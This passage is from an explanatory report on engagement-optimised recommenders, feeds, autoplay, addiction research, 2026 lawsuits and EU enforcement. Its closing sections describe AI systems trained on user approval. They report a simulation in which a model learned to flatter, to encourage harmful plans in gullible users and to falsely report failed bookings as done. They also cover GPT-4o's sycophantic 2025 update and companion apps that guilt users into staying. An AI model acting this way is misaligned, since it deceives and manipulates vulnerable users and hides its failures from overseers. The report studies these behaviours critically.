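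The two experiments that used browser extensions did change how people felt about the other party. But Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts for one group, whereas switching feeds on X raised the share of political posts only from 47% to 50%. The results may well differ because hostile posts affect feelings but X's ranking adds too few of them to matter.

### Rabbit holes on YouTube

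In the most famous accusation against a recommender, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in 2018 that YouTube's recommendations seemed to "constantly up the stakes", leading viewers to more and more extreme videos on any subject. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "filter bubble", where recommendations match what a viewer already likes, from a "rabbit hole" like the one Tufekci described, where they also become more extreme over time.

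Early research gave some support to the idea that ranking by engagement selects harmful content. Ribeiro and others followed nearly 6 million commenters across 349 YouTube channels and found that people who commented on milder fringe channels often went on to comment on far-right ones. The comments don't show whether YouTube's recommendations caused this shift, and the study found no direct recommendations from mainstream media channels to the far-right ones.

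Test accounts provide more direct evidence about the recommender, because researchers can record everything it offers them. One study with 100,000 automated accounts argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme videos, though the increase in extremity along a chain of recommendations was small. *Dangerous by Design*, by the advocacy group Tech Transparency Project, reports strong filter bubbles, particularly for accounts that watched Fox News. But recommending more Fox News to an account that already watches it shows only that the recommender responds to viewing history. Showing that it increases partisan viewing would require knowing what the viewer would have watched otherwise.

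Real users' browsing histories show what people watched but not what YouTube offered them. In these histories, viewing of radical videos did not increase over time on average, and people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches. The researchers took the viewing histories of 125 users and set up four automated accounts for each. All four first watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, to give YouTube the same record of the person's tastes. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one clicked the top recommendation in the sidebar, one a random recommendation in the sidebar and one a random recommendation on the home page.

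The accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts that had been watching far-right videos switched to mainstream ones. After about 30 mainstream videos, the far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar, although a few remained on the home page even after 90.

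This is good evidence against a general rabbit hole, but it doesn't quite show what would happen without a recommender. YouTube had probably recommended some of the real person's 60 videos, and a committed partisan may have picked the most partisan recommendations. Nearly any other rule for choosing videos, including the popularity baseline, would also look moderate compared with the choices of someone who watches mostly far-right videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues established that heavy partisan viewers want more partisan material than YouTube suggests to them.

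To test whether recommended videos change people's minds, Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the others the two sides were balanced.

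Compared with balanced recommendations, the slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos in what liberals chose to watch by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. Most comparisons found no detectable change in people's opinions, and the two exceptions were small shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people a series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and again found only minimal shifts in opinion overall.

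Participants in the first three experiments watched for an average of 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment but very short compared with years of watching YouTube. The experiments also couldn't detect an effect confined to a few susceptible people. This matters because heavy far-right viewing is rare, appearing in only 1.1% of the viewing histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues sampled. A recommender could badly affect a tenth of these viewers without changing any average that the researchers measured.

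The more reassuring studies of recommendations were also all done after YouTube changed its system in 2019. YouTube claimed that the changes cut the watch time of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50% to 70%. Nobody outside the company can now test the old version. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by making their recommendations more slanted than YouTube's real ones, but they used videos and recommendations from the later period.

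If YouTube's figure is right, the critics had a point, because changing the recommender could hardly have removed so much of that viewing unless the old version had been causing a lot of it. This doesn't establish that the old YouTube radicalised people, but it does mean that the later, milder findings describe engagement ranking after YouTube had deliberately restrained it.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

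Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed shows how a ranking can change what people produce. Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour posts from friends and family over those from businesses and the media. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns inaction at Facebook* (2021) reports that one reason was research suggesting that content from brands and publishers was worse for people's well-being. The new formula counted "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and reshares.

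Comments are a poor proxy for meaning, since people comment a lot when they argue. In internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained, staff warned that the change was making Facebook "an angrier place". According to Political Wire's summary of the reporting, *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021), the company's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism because such posts drew comments and reactions. They also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

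The company had heard similar warnings before. Common Dreams (2020) quotes an internal slide that read "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness", and cites the *Journal*'s finding that executives knew of the problem in 2018 and declined to act.

Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that its ranking changes were not to blame for the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. His reply appears in an article by the News Media Alliance, a publishers' lobby with its own grievances about the change. Stone was right about the history, since American polarisation has been rising for forty years. But his reply did not address the warnings from staff, which were about what was happening to posts on Facebook.

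These documents are a journalist's selection of staff memos, with no control group, so we can't use them to measure how much angrier content on Facebook became. But they do cover how publishers adapt to a ranking, which the feed experiments miss.

A simple calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose 10% of posts are hostile, and ranking makes a hostile post one and a half times as likely to be shown as any other. Suppose also that publishers notice this, and the hostile share of what they write doubles.

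| | Hostile share in an unranked feed | Hostile share in the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Before publishers adapt | 10% | 14% |
| After publishers adapt | 20% | 27% |

A study that compares the two feeds after publishers have adapted will find a difference of 7 percentage points. The ranking's full effect is 17 points, because without it the share would still be 10%. The Twitter study has this limitation, as its researchers point out. If users had already learned to write angry tweets, the newest-first timeline would have contained many of them too.

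### Closed catalogues, prices and where they fail

Netflix is much less exposed to this process because it vets its catalogue and viewers can't reply to what they watch. A series also takes a year or more to make, so producers can't adjust their work each day to what got attention the day before.

Whether people pay also affects what a ranking selects. Commenting is free, and a formula that counts comments gives an angry one as much weight as a friendly one. Few people spend money on a product because it annoys them, and a firm loses money when disappointed customers return a purchase or cancel a subscription.

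YouTube is a useful check on this explanation because anyone can upload a video, most people watch without paying, and creators compete fiercely for recommendations. If open supply were enough to produce harmful selection, the later audits should have found a lot of it, and they did not. Evidently, open supply makes harm possible, but how much occurs depends on what the company filters out.

The explanation also fails because a title the company has approved can still be harmful. In 2017 Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenager's suicide. In 2019, after long criticism, it cut the scene showing her death. A recommender that correctly predicts which teenagers will finish such a series may well select the ones it would harm most.

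Online marketplaces have even weaker protection, because outside sellers supply many of their products and compete for prominence. The only remaining safeguard is the price, which doesn't protect customers who want a harmful product. Families have sued Amazon over a product that relatives used to end their lives, alleging that the site's automatic suggestions paired it with other items bought for the same purpose.

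The usual way of recommending products makes such pairings quite likely. A book that encourages self-starvation might sell 300 copies on a site with millions of products. If 100 of the buyers also bought a second book of the same kind, a system that recommends what the same customers buy will show the second book on the first book's page. A bestseller list would never show either of them. Personalisation therefore selects worse content for that page than the popularity baseline does, and a more accurate system would select the second book more reliably.

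The shop experiments would not have detected this because they measured averages over hundreds of thousands of shopping trips, and the page for an obscure book contributes almost nothing to an average. The finding that three-quarters of clicks on Amazon's recommendations would have happened anyway may not apply here, since the reader of the first book might never have heard of the second.

Such cases should be cheaper to fix than a hostile feed. A shop could remove the book, or switch off suggestions on a few thousand sensitive pages, and lose hardly any revenue. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, about a tenth of the posts X users saw were hostile, so X would have to change far more of its product.

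## Whether users are hooked: self-control experiments, surveys and court evidence

A person can spend two hours a night on a feed of harmless videos and regret it every morning. Viewing time and video content wouldn't reveal that regret, so researchers have looked for it by paying people to use their phones less, letting them lock themselves out of apps, and switching off features that keep them watching.

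There is good evidence that many people use social media more than they would choose to. In the best experiment, a lack of self-control accounts for an estimated 31% of the time American adults spent on five popular apps and their phones' web browsers. It is much less clear that ranking is responsible, because the experiment didn't separate its effect from those of endless scrolling, notifications or having friends on the apps. The American court cases of 2026 don't settle that question either.

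### What "addicted" can mean

People use the word for at least four conditions, and someone can have one without the others.

| Condition | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | Spending many hours on something | Measure the time |
| Habit | Use today increases the desire for more tomorrow | Reduce use for a while and see whether it stays lower afterwards |
| Self-control problem | Using more than one would choose for oneself in advance | Offer limits that are hard to break and see whether people set them |
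| Clinical addiction | Loss of control that seriously damages a person's life | A clinician's assessment |

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song define addiction as a habit combined with a self-control problem, as is typical with cigarettes and alcohol. Either can occur without the other, since a pianist may want to play more the more they practise without lacking self-control, and someone who overeats at every wedding may not have formed a habit.

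The clinical definition of addiction is much stricter. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder as a medical condition. Clinicians diagnose it when someone can't control their gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and carries on despite the harm. This pattern must normally last at least a year and seriously damage the person's family life, work or studies. There is no separate diagnosis for social media or streaming. Someone who loses twenty minutes' sleep to Instagram most nights could be addicted in the economists' sense without coming close to a clinical diagnosis.

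### Paying people to stop, and letting them stop themselves

Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, near the start of the coronavirus pandemic. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other:

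- A bonus paid people $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. This tests for habit, because use should return to normal as soon as the payments stop unless cutting down has weakened the desire.
- A limit function let people set a daily maximum for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, so in most cases someone who reached the limit late at night couldn't simply raise it. This tests for a self-control problem, because people who always use their phones as much as they intend to have no reason to restrict themselves.

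The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. People still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Some of their use was therefore habit, although about two-thirds of the reduction disappeared when the payments stopped.

The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants earned nothing by setting limits, yet 78% set ones strict enough to constrain their use and kept using them into the final weeks. The effect declined only slightly, so novelty can't explain much of it.

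People did not value the limits very highly. On average, they would give up $4.20 for three weeks of access. The limits saved them 22 minutes a day, or 7.7 hours over the three weeks, so they would give up about 55 cents for each hour kept off the apps. That fits a common annoyance better than a seriously damaging compulsion, unless people underestimated how serious their problem was.

They did recognise most of it. The control group underestimated its future use by only 6 minutes a day, or about 4%, so the two-selves model's assumption that users foresee their own behaviour looks roughly right for the average participant.

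But people didn't fully act on what they knew. Those due to receive the bonus learned about it three weeks in advance, so they could have made it easier to earn by starting to break the habit early. They made only about 12% of the adjustment that Allcott and colleagues' model predicts for someone who takes habits fully into account.

Both treatments made people less likely to report using their phones for longer than they intended, losing sleep because of them or struggling to put them down. Their screen time also moved closer to what they considered ideal. The bonus improved concentration but had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression, though earlier experiments that Allcott and colleagues cite found that social media use can lower well-being.

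### From 22 minutes a day to 31% of use

The limits reduced use by only 16%. The estimate of 31% is higher because it includes the effect of habit. Extra use caused by poor self-control today increases the desire for use tomorrow, which leads to more use, and so on.

The bonus results allow a rough check. People gave up 56 minutes a day while it lasted, then 19, then 12. If the later savings kept shrinking at the same rate, they would add up to about 52 minutes, or 0.92 of a minute for every minute given up at first. A permanent reduction of 22 minutes would therefore grow to

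22 × (1 + 0.92) ≈ 42 minutes a day

Allcott and colleagues' full model gives 48 minutes, or 31% of participants' initial use. Five years later, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song still put the share at about a third in their policy brief *Digital addiction* (2026).

The estimate relies on a simplified model in which demand is linear and habits fade at a constant rate. It also assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely. If they removed only some, the true share is higher. Most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried also raised the estimate.

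Recruitment could have had the opposite effect, because people who answer an advertisement for a study of phone use, and then install an app that tracks it, may be unusually worried about their screen time. Allcott and colleagues adjusted the sample to look more like the American population, which raised the estimate, but matching on demographics doesn't remove any difference in how worried people are. The surveys also walked participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers suspect that simply offering the function would have had less effect.

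A bigger difficulty for testing recommenders is that the experiment treated each app as a whole. A limit on Instagram restricts people's access to their messages and to who liked their photographs, as well as to the ranked feed. Participants also counted web browsers among the most tempting apps on their phones, even though browsers don't depend on a ranked feed, so a self-control problem evidently doesn't require learned ranking.

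Researchers could measure how much ranking contributes to self-control problems by giving all participants the limit function and half of them a chronological feed as well. If ranking causes the problem, people with the chronological feed should use the limits less. People spent less time on a chronological feed in the 2020 election experiment, but that doesn't show whether ranking causes self-control problems.

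### Netflix without the countdown

Netflix starts the next episode five seconds after the closing credits begin, unless the viewer intervenes. Since 2020 subscribers have been able to turn this autoplay off, but only in the account settings on the web. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), by Brennan Schaffner and others, measured the effects of turning it off.

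In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 76 Americans who watched Netflix at least three times a week. Half of them, chosen at random, turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. Everyone then requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers, so that viewing in this period could be compared with the previous six months.

Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day on average and shortened sessions by 17 minutes. The gap between one programme and the next grew by only 24 seconds, apparently long enough for some people to decide to stop. The time between sessions didn't change, so people didn't appear to make up for shorter sessions by coming back sooner.

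These are large effects for a feature that just starts a timer. In Netflix's holdback experiment, two months of improvements to the recommender added about 20 seconds to the daily viewing of someone who watches for an hour and a half. Autoplay added about sixty times as much in Schaffner's experiment.

That comparison understates the recommender's effect, since one experiment removed a whole feature and the other only held back some updates. A fairer comparison for autoplay is the simulation that replaced Netflix's recommendations with random titles, which reduced days with a play by 16%. If Schaffner's participants normally watched for two hours a day, 21 minutes would be 17.5% of their viewing. The five-second timer might therefore matter about as much as all of Netflix's personalisation, although one figure measures minutes watched and the other measures days with a play.

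Recommendations also influence what people start watching, while autoplay influences when they stop. To measure how much people rely on recommendations, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* counts only the first play in each session, because later plays are often just the next episode.

Schaffner's experiment was small and short, and its participants knew which feature they had turned off. Over several months they might have got used to pressing the button. The researchers also excluded anyone who had already turned autoplay off, so the sample left out some of the people who dislike it most.

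It is also unclear whether people wanted the 21 minutes of viewing they lost. Schaffner argues in the University of Chicago's *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay* that five seconds is hardly enough for viewers to reconsider why they opened Netflix. But participants generally felt in control of their viewing before the experiment, and they disagreed about whether autoplay's effects outweighed its benefits. Any inconvenience reduces use, even one that people don't want, such as a television that takes five minutes to warm up. A better test of self-control would be to put the autoplay switch on everyone's television screen and see who chose to leave it off.

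### Binge-watching and compulsive buying

The autoplay study cites research that links binge-watching to addiction-like behaviour, poorer physical health and lower mental well-being. These links alone don't prove that binge-watching causes the problems. In interviews with 20 regular Netflix users, summarised by the University of Chicago, most said they watched to manage their mood, often alone. They usually decided to watch because they were bored, exhausted or generally unhappy. Unhappy people would therefore watch more even if watching did them no harm.

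People can also binge with little help from a recommender. Once someone has started a series, the next episode is the obvious thing to watch, and the writers try to make it hard to resist. A recommender could still contribute by steering people towards series that are hard to stop watching, though Netflix's holdback experiment gave little sign of this.

There is even less evidence about shopping. Psychiatrists described compulsive buying long before online shops existed, so it doesn't require recommendations, but they could make it worse. The averages in the shop experiments could hide this. Suppose that compulsive buyers made 50 of every thousand shopping trips in Wan and colleagues' experiment, and would have made three purchases on those 50 trips without recommendations. If the one extra purchase per thousand trips was theirs, recommendations would have increased their buying by a third.

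A shop could test the effect of its recommendations by hiding them from a random half of the customers whose records suggest a problem, for example by showing frequent large orders late at night. Fixed features, which involve no learning, deserve the same scrutiny. One-click ordering, like autoplay, removes a moment when a person might reconsider.

### Ranking, scrolling and notifications

*WatchLens* (2026) took the opposite approach to the autoplay study. It built a video site and changed only the rule for choosing recommendations on the page where people watch a video, keeping the home feed, the interface and the pool of videos the same. When the rule favoured similar videos, people watched more videos per session, and their total watch time rose by a larger percentage.

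Ranking can therefore lengthen sessions when nothing else about a site changes. But recommending similar videos is a simple rule that doesn't require a system trained to maximise engagement. The experiment also measured only how long people stayed, not whether they were glad they did.

Sending notifications at all is a fixed design choice, but a learned ranking system can choose which message each person gets. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) reanalyses a week-long test on about 2,000 Netflix members and describes push messages, such as a reminder that a show has come out, as having a strong positive effect on engagement. At Kuaishou, a better system for choosing each person's messages raised the number of daily users by less than 0.2%.

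Ranking and design also strengthen each other's effects, which makes it hard to divide the blame between them. Endless scrolling is more tempting when the next post is likely to be good, and a good ranker can show people more posts when the feed never ends. Suppose people spend 20 minutes on an app with neither feature, 25 with endless scrolling alone, 30 with ranking alone and 50 with both. Starting from the version with both, removing ranking would cut use by 25 minutes, and removing endless scrolling would cut it by 20. Those cuts add up to 45 minutes, but removing both features would cut use by only 30.

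Fixed features, like the ranking, can result from optimising for engagement. Firms routinely A/B test designs and may keep a feature such as autoplay with a five-second timer because it increases viewing. If so, the prediction that optimising for engagement hooks people could be partly right even if the learning system contributes little, because testing fixed features may be enough.

### Verdicts and settlements in the United States

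On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The verdict was for $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that campaigners welcomed this verdict and one in New Mexico the day before as the end of an era for the industry.

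In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Both companies appealed in July. Meta disputes the jury's conclusion that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026)).

This verdict, now under appeal, is a civil jury's finding that the design of these services more likely than not harmed one young woman. It doesn't estimate how many other users the services harmed or measure how much of the harm came from ranking.

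Plaintiffs also have a legal reason to emphasise design, because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A complaint about endless scrolling faces fewer legal obstacles than one about the videos in the feed. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* reports that plaintiffs in a second Los Angeles case alleged that features like endless scrolling had kept them hooked. Given this legal incentive, the prominence of such features in these lawsuits is poor evidence that they do more harm than ranking does.

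The largest case went to trial in Oakland in August. A lawyer for more than two dozen states told a federal jury that Meta had tried for years to hook children while hiding what it knew about harm to mental health. Meta described its safety practices as best-in-class (Law360's *'Profits Won'*). The states had begun investigating after newspapers, starting with the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, reported on the company's internal documents. Such documents can show what a company knew and intended, which matters a great deal in court, but they don't measure a feature's effect.

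Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had just begun to testify when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. That is about a month of its 2025 revenue. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, lists the main changes that Meta agreed to make for children:

- a hard cap on daily use, and enforced pauses
- no push notifications during school hours on weekdays
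- limits on features that encourage comparison, such as counts of likes
- stronger age checks and parental controls
- controls on bullying and on harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm

Most of these changes restrict time or fixed features, and only the last directly concerns what the feed selects. Allcott and colleagues' results give the cap some support, since the limits they tested worked partly because people couldn't easily override them. But their participants were adults who chose their own limits. A cap that a company imposes on children may work differently, and children may move to another app when they reach it.

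The settlement ended the trial before the jury reached a verdict. Meta also settled with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles case on 30 October, during jury selection, which left Snap as the only defendant (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Settlements are weaker evidence of harm than verdicts, because a company may pay to avoid the risk and publicity of a trial even if it expects to win.

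### The European Commission's cases

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, so the European Commission doesn't have to prove that TikTok harmed a particular person.

In a February 2026 press release, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, the European Commission objected to TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender together. It accused TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out endless scrolling, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender.

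At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesman said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on TikTok, and blamed the same four features. That is heavy use, but it doesn't show that these children want to stop or that the design is the reason. The spokesman also said that TikTok is by far the most used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds, which is more worrying because many of them are presumably losing sleep. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

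In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook, naming the same four kinds of feature (MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026)).

A further case against TikTok, announced on 6 November, is the most relevant to recommenders because it concerns the ranking itself. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials believed it was the first enforcement action of its kind in the world. The officials obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They focused on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as clips about what someone eats in a day. They considered these harmless individually, but damaging when a vulnerable teenager sees hundreds of them.

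According to the Commission, TikTok's attempts to vary the feed don't work, refreshing it helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. In the YouTube experiment, by contrast, far-right suggestions soon faded from the sidebar, but that experiment involved different content on a different platform. Outsiders can't repeat the Commission's tests because officials keep the methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

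The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and give more weight to what people explicitly say they want. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see, as Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok can contest the findings before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of the company's annual revenue. In September the Commission also proposed a law that would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children.

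If the Commission is right about the feed, the ranking can hook people without being designed to. A system that recommends more of whatever a person watches will show a sad teenager more videos about sadness, just as it shows a cook more recipes. The Commission's evidence that this happens is more direct than its evidence that the repetition harms people, which rests at least partly on expert judgement.

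TikTok may have better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had made changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from about 10% of its users. One of those users was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death alone can't show whether the changes would have protected him. But the 10% were a control group, as in Netflix's holdback experiment, so TikTok could compare them with other users to see whether the repetition kept people watching. If it had also surveyed both groups, it could see whether the repetition made them feel worse.

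## When the optimised system writes the content

A recommender can only show people content that already exists. If no existing video would keep a particular person watching until three in the morning, the recommender can offer only the closest match. A generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can write something new for that person, and training can change what it writes.

In the bell-curve model of a catalogue, the most engaging of a million titles scores about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. Suppose a developer has a model write 1,000 drafts, keeps the most engaging tenth, and retrains the model until its average draft matches their average engagement. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the spread stays the same, three such rounds raise the average draft to about 5.3, above the best of the million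 titles, using only 3,000 drafts. Real training gains less per round, partly because the drafts become more alike. But each round builds on the last, whereas enlarging a catalogue brings smaller and smaller gains.

So far, AI-generated video has added little to engagement. Chatbots trained on their users' approval have caused more serious problems, in simulations and in one well-documented case at OpenAI.

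### Advertisements made to order

Kuaishou has directly compared choosing existing videos with generating new ones. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system that predicts what content and style a user would respond to, turns the prediction into a shot-by-shot script, and uses AI agents to produce the pictures, sound and effects. Its training mainly rewards clicks, purchases and similar reactions, but also penalises videos that fall below a set standard of quality or relevance.

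| Advertising system | Revenue compared with the older recommender |
|---|---|
| New recommender, existing videos | +3.5% |
| The same, with better descriptions of each video | +4.5% |
| The same, with generated videos as well | +5.5% |

Generation therefore added about 1%. Cheng and colleagues attribute a 1.87% gain to it, but that figure compares the last row with the first, so about half of the gain comes from the better descriptions.

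This is still a limited form of generation. Making a video takes too long to do while someone waits, so Kuaishou makes videos in advance and shows the same ones to people with similar interests. An advertisement also has to feature a product, which limits what the system can invent. The first version of this technology did not produce a leap in revenue, and the result is not evidence about time spent.

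### Training a chatbot on thumbs up

A chatbot can respond immediately to everything the user has just told it. During training, the model usually learns to predict text, then imitates examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then learns from judgements about which answers are better (preference training). Paid annotators often make those judgements, but a company can also use its own users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which cost nothing and are closer to a measure of engagement.

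Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this kind of training. They started with a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that had already had safety training. In each round the model talked to simulated users, a second language model rated its replies as those users would, and the researchers trained the first model towards the replies with the best ratings. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. The model learned different behaviour in each of four settings:

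- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to report that the booking had gone through, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.
- Some users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks.
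- In political chats, the model learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

Most of this behaviour was rare before training but appeared within a few rounds. This is not very surprising on its own, because the researchers had designed the simulated users to reward it. In the more important experiment, they made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning these users would give a thumbs up to harmful encouragement. The gameable users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent and gave harmful advice low ratings.

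Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not state that these users were gullible.

A company might easily miss this, because only about 20 of every 1,000 conversations it read at random would be with gameable users. The model trained with 2% gameable users also scored no worse than the original on standard tests of toxicity and of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking chats the trained model switched from lying about the booking to subtler attempts to talk people out of travelling.

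In the recommender simulations by Kasirzadeh and Evans, manipulation benefited only a system that planned ahead. Williams and colleagues' model learned harmful behaviour from conversations of just one or two turns, so a short horizon offers less protection when the system can write whatever earns immediate approval. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm.

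The study's main weakness is that it involved no real people. Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies, which is plausible. It is unknown how large that minority is or how reliably a chatbot could identify it among real people. The researchers also found similar behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

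### Where the flattery comes from

Later research has tried to explain why preference training would make a chatbot more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that it does so when sycophantic answers are more common among the highest-scoring answers than among the model's answers overall. Suppose 30% of a model's draft answers agree with a user's false belief. Training will increase agreement if 45% of the top-scoring drafts agree with the belief, and should reduce it if only 20% do.

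However, preference training may not be the main cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy after each training stage of three openly published models. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn to imitate good answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. For example, one model sided with users' stated opinions 72% of the time after its initial training on text, 85% after supervised fine-tuning and 92% after preference training.

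So a chatbot's flattery is poor evidence that its developer optimised it for engagement, because the chatbot may have copied flattery from its training examples. But these findings don't contradict Williams and colleagues, who trained on ratings from the same users the model was talking to. Like an annotator's ratings, a user's own ratings can teach a model what people like in general, but they can also teach it what works on that kind of user.

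### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI gave user ratings a larger role in spring 2025, when GPT-4o was a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update that spring added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

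Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' positive response. Netflix also follows its A/B tests when they conflict with human judgement, but OpenAI regretted doing so within days.

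The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then the problem was public. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called it "a big story" and had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it.

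OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its fuller account, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including to memory and to how recent the training data was. Its early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. We therefore can't tell how much of the change in behaviour was caused by the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also did not publish figures on whether people used ChatGPT more.

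The company promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to give more weight to its testers' impressions, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes address how the company chooses which models to release as well as how it trains them. This matters because agreeable behaviour scored well on both the A/B test and the new reward, so the test could not serve as an independent check.

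The episode is the best real-world evidence that optimising a chatbot for approval can make it worse for its users. It also suggests that a company can notice and reverse such a change quickly, at least when the flattery is obvious to everyone. The targeted behaviour in Williams and colleagues' simulation would have been much harder to notice.

Yang and colleagues mention more serious cases that people have linked to sycophantic chatbots, including reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, some of which led to lawsuits against OpenAI. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising chatbots for well-being, describes relatives who read the transcripts and found ordinary supportive language that the user had taken as confirming a delusion. These cases show how harm could happen, but not how often it does or whether training on approval caused it.

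### Companion chatbots and dependence

Conversation is the product of companion apps, so the companies that make them have an obvious reason to prolong it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of how six major companion apps responded when users said goodbye. Five used manipulative replies, such as appeals to guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or descriptions of the character physically holding the user back. These tactics significantly increased engagement among the general public. Netflix's five-second countdown also intervenes when someone might stop, but it can't appeal to guilt. However, the designers could have instructed the apps to reply this way, so the audit is not evidence that training on engagement produced the replies.

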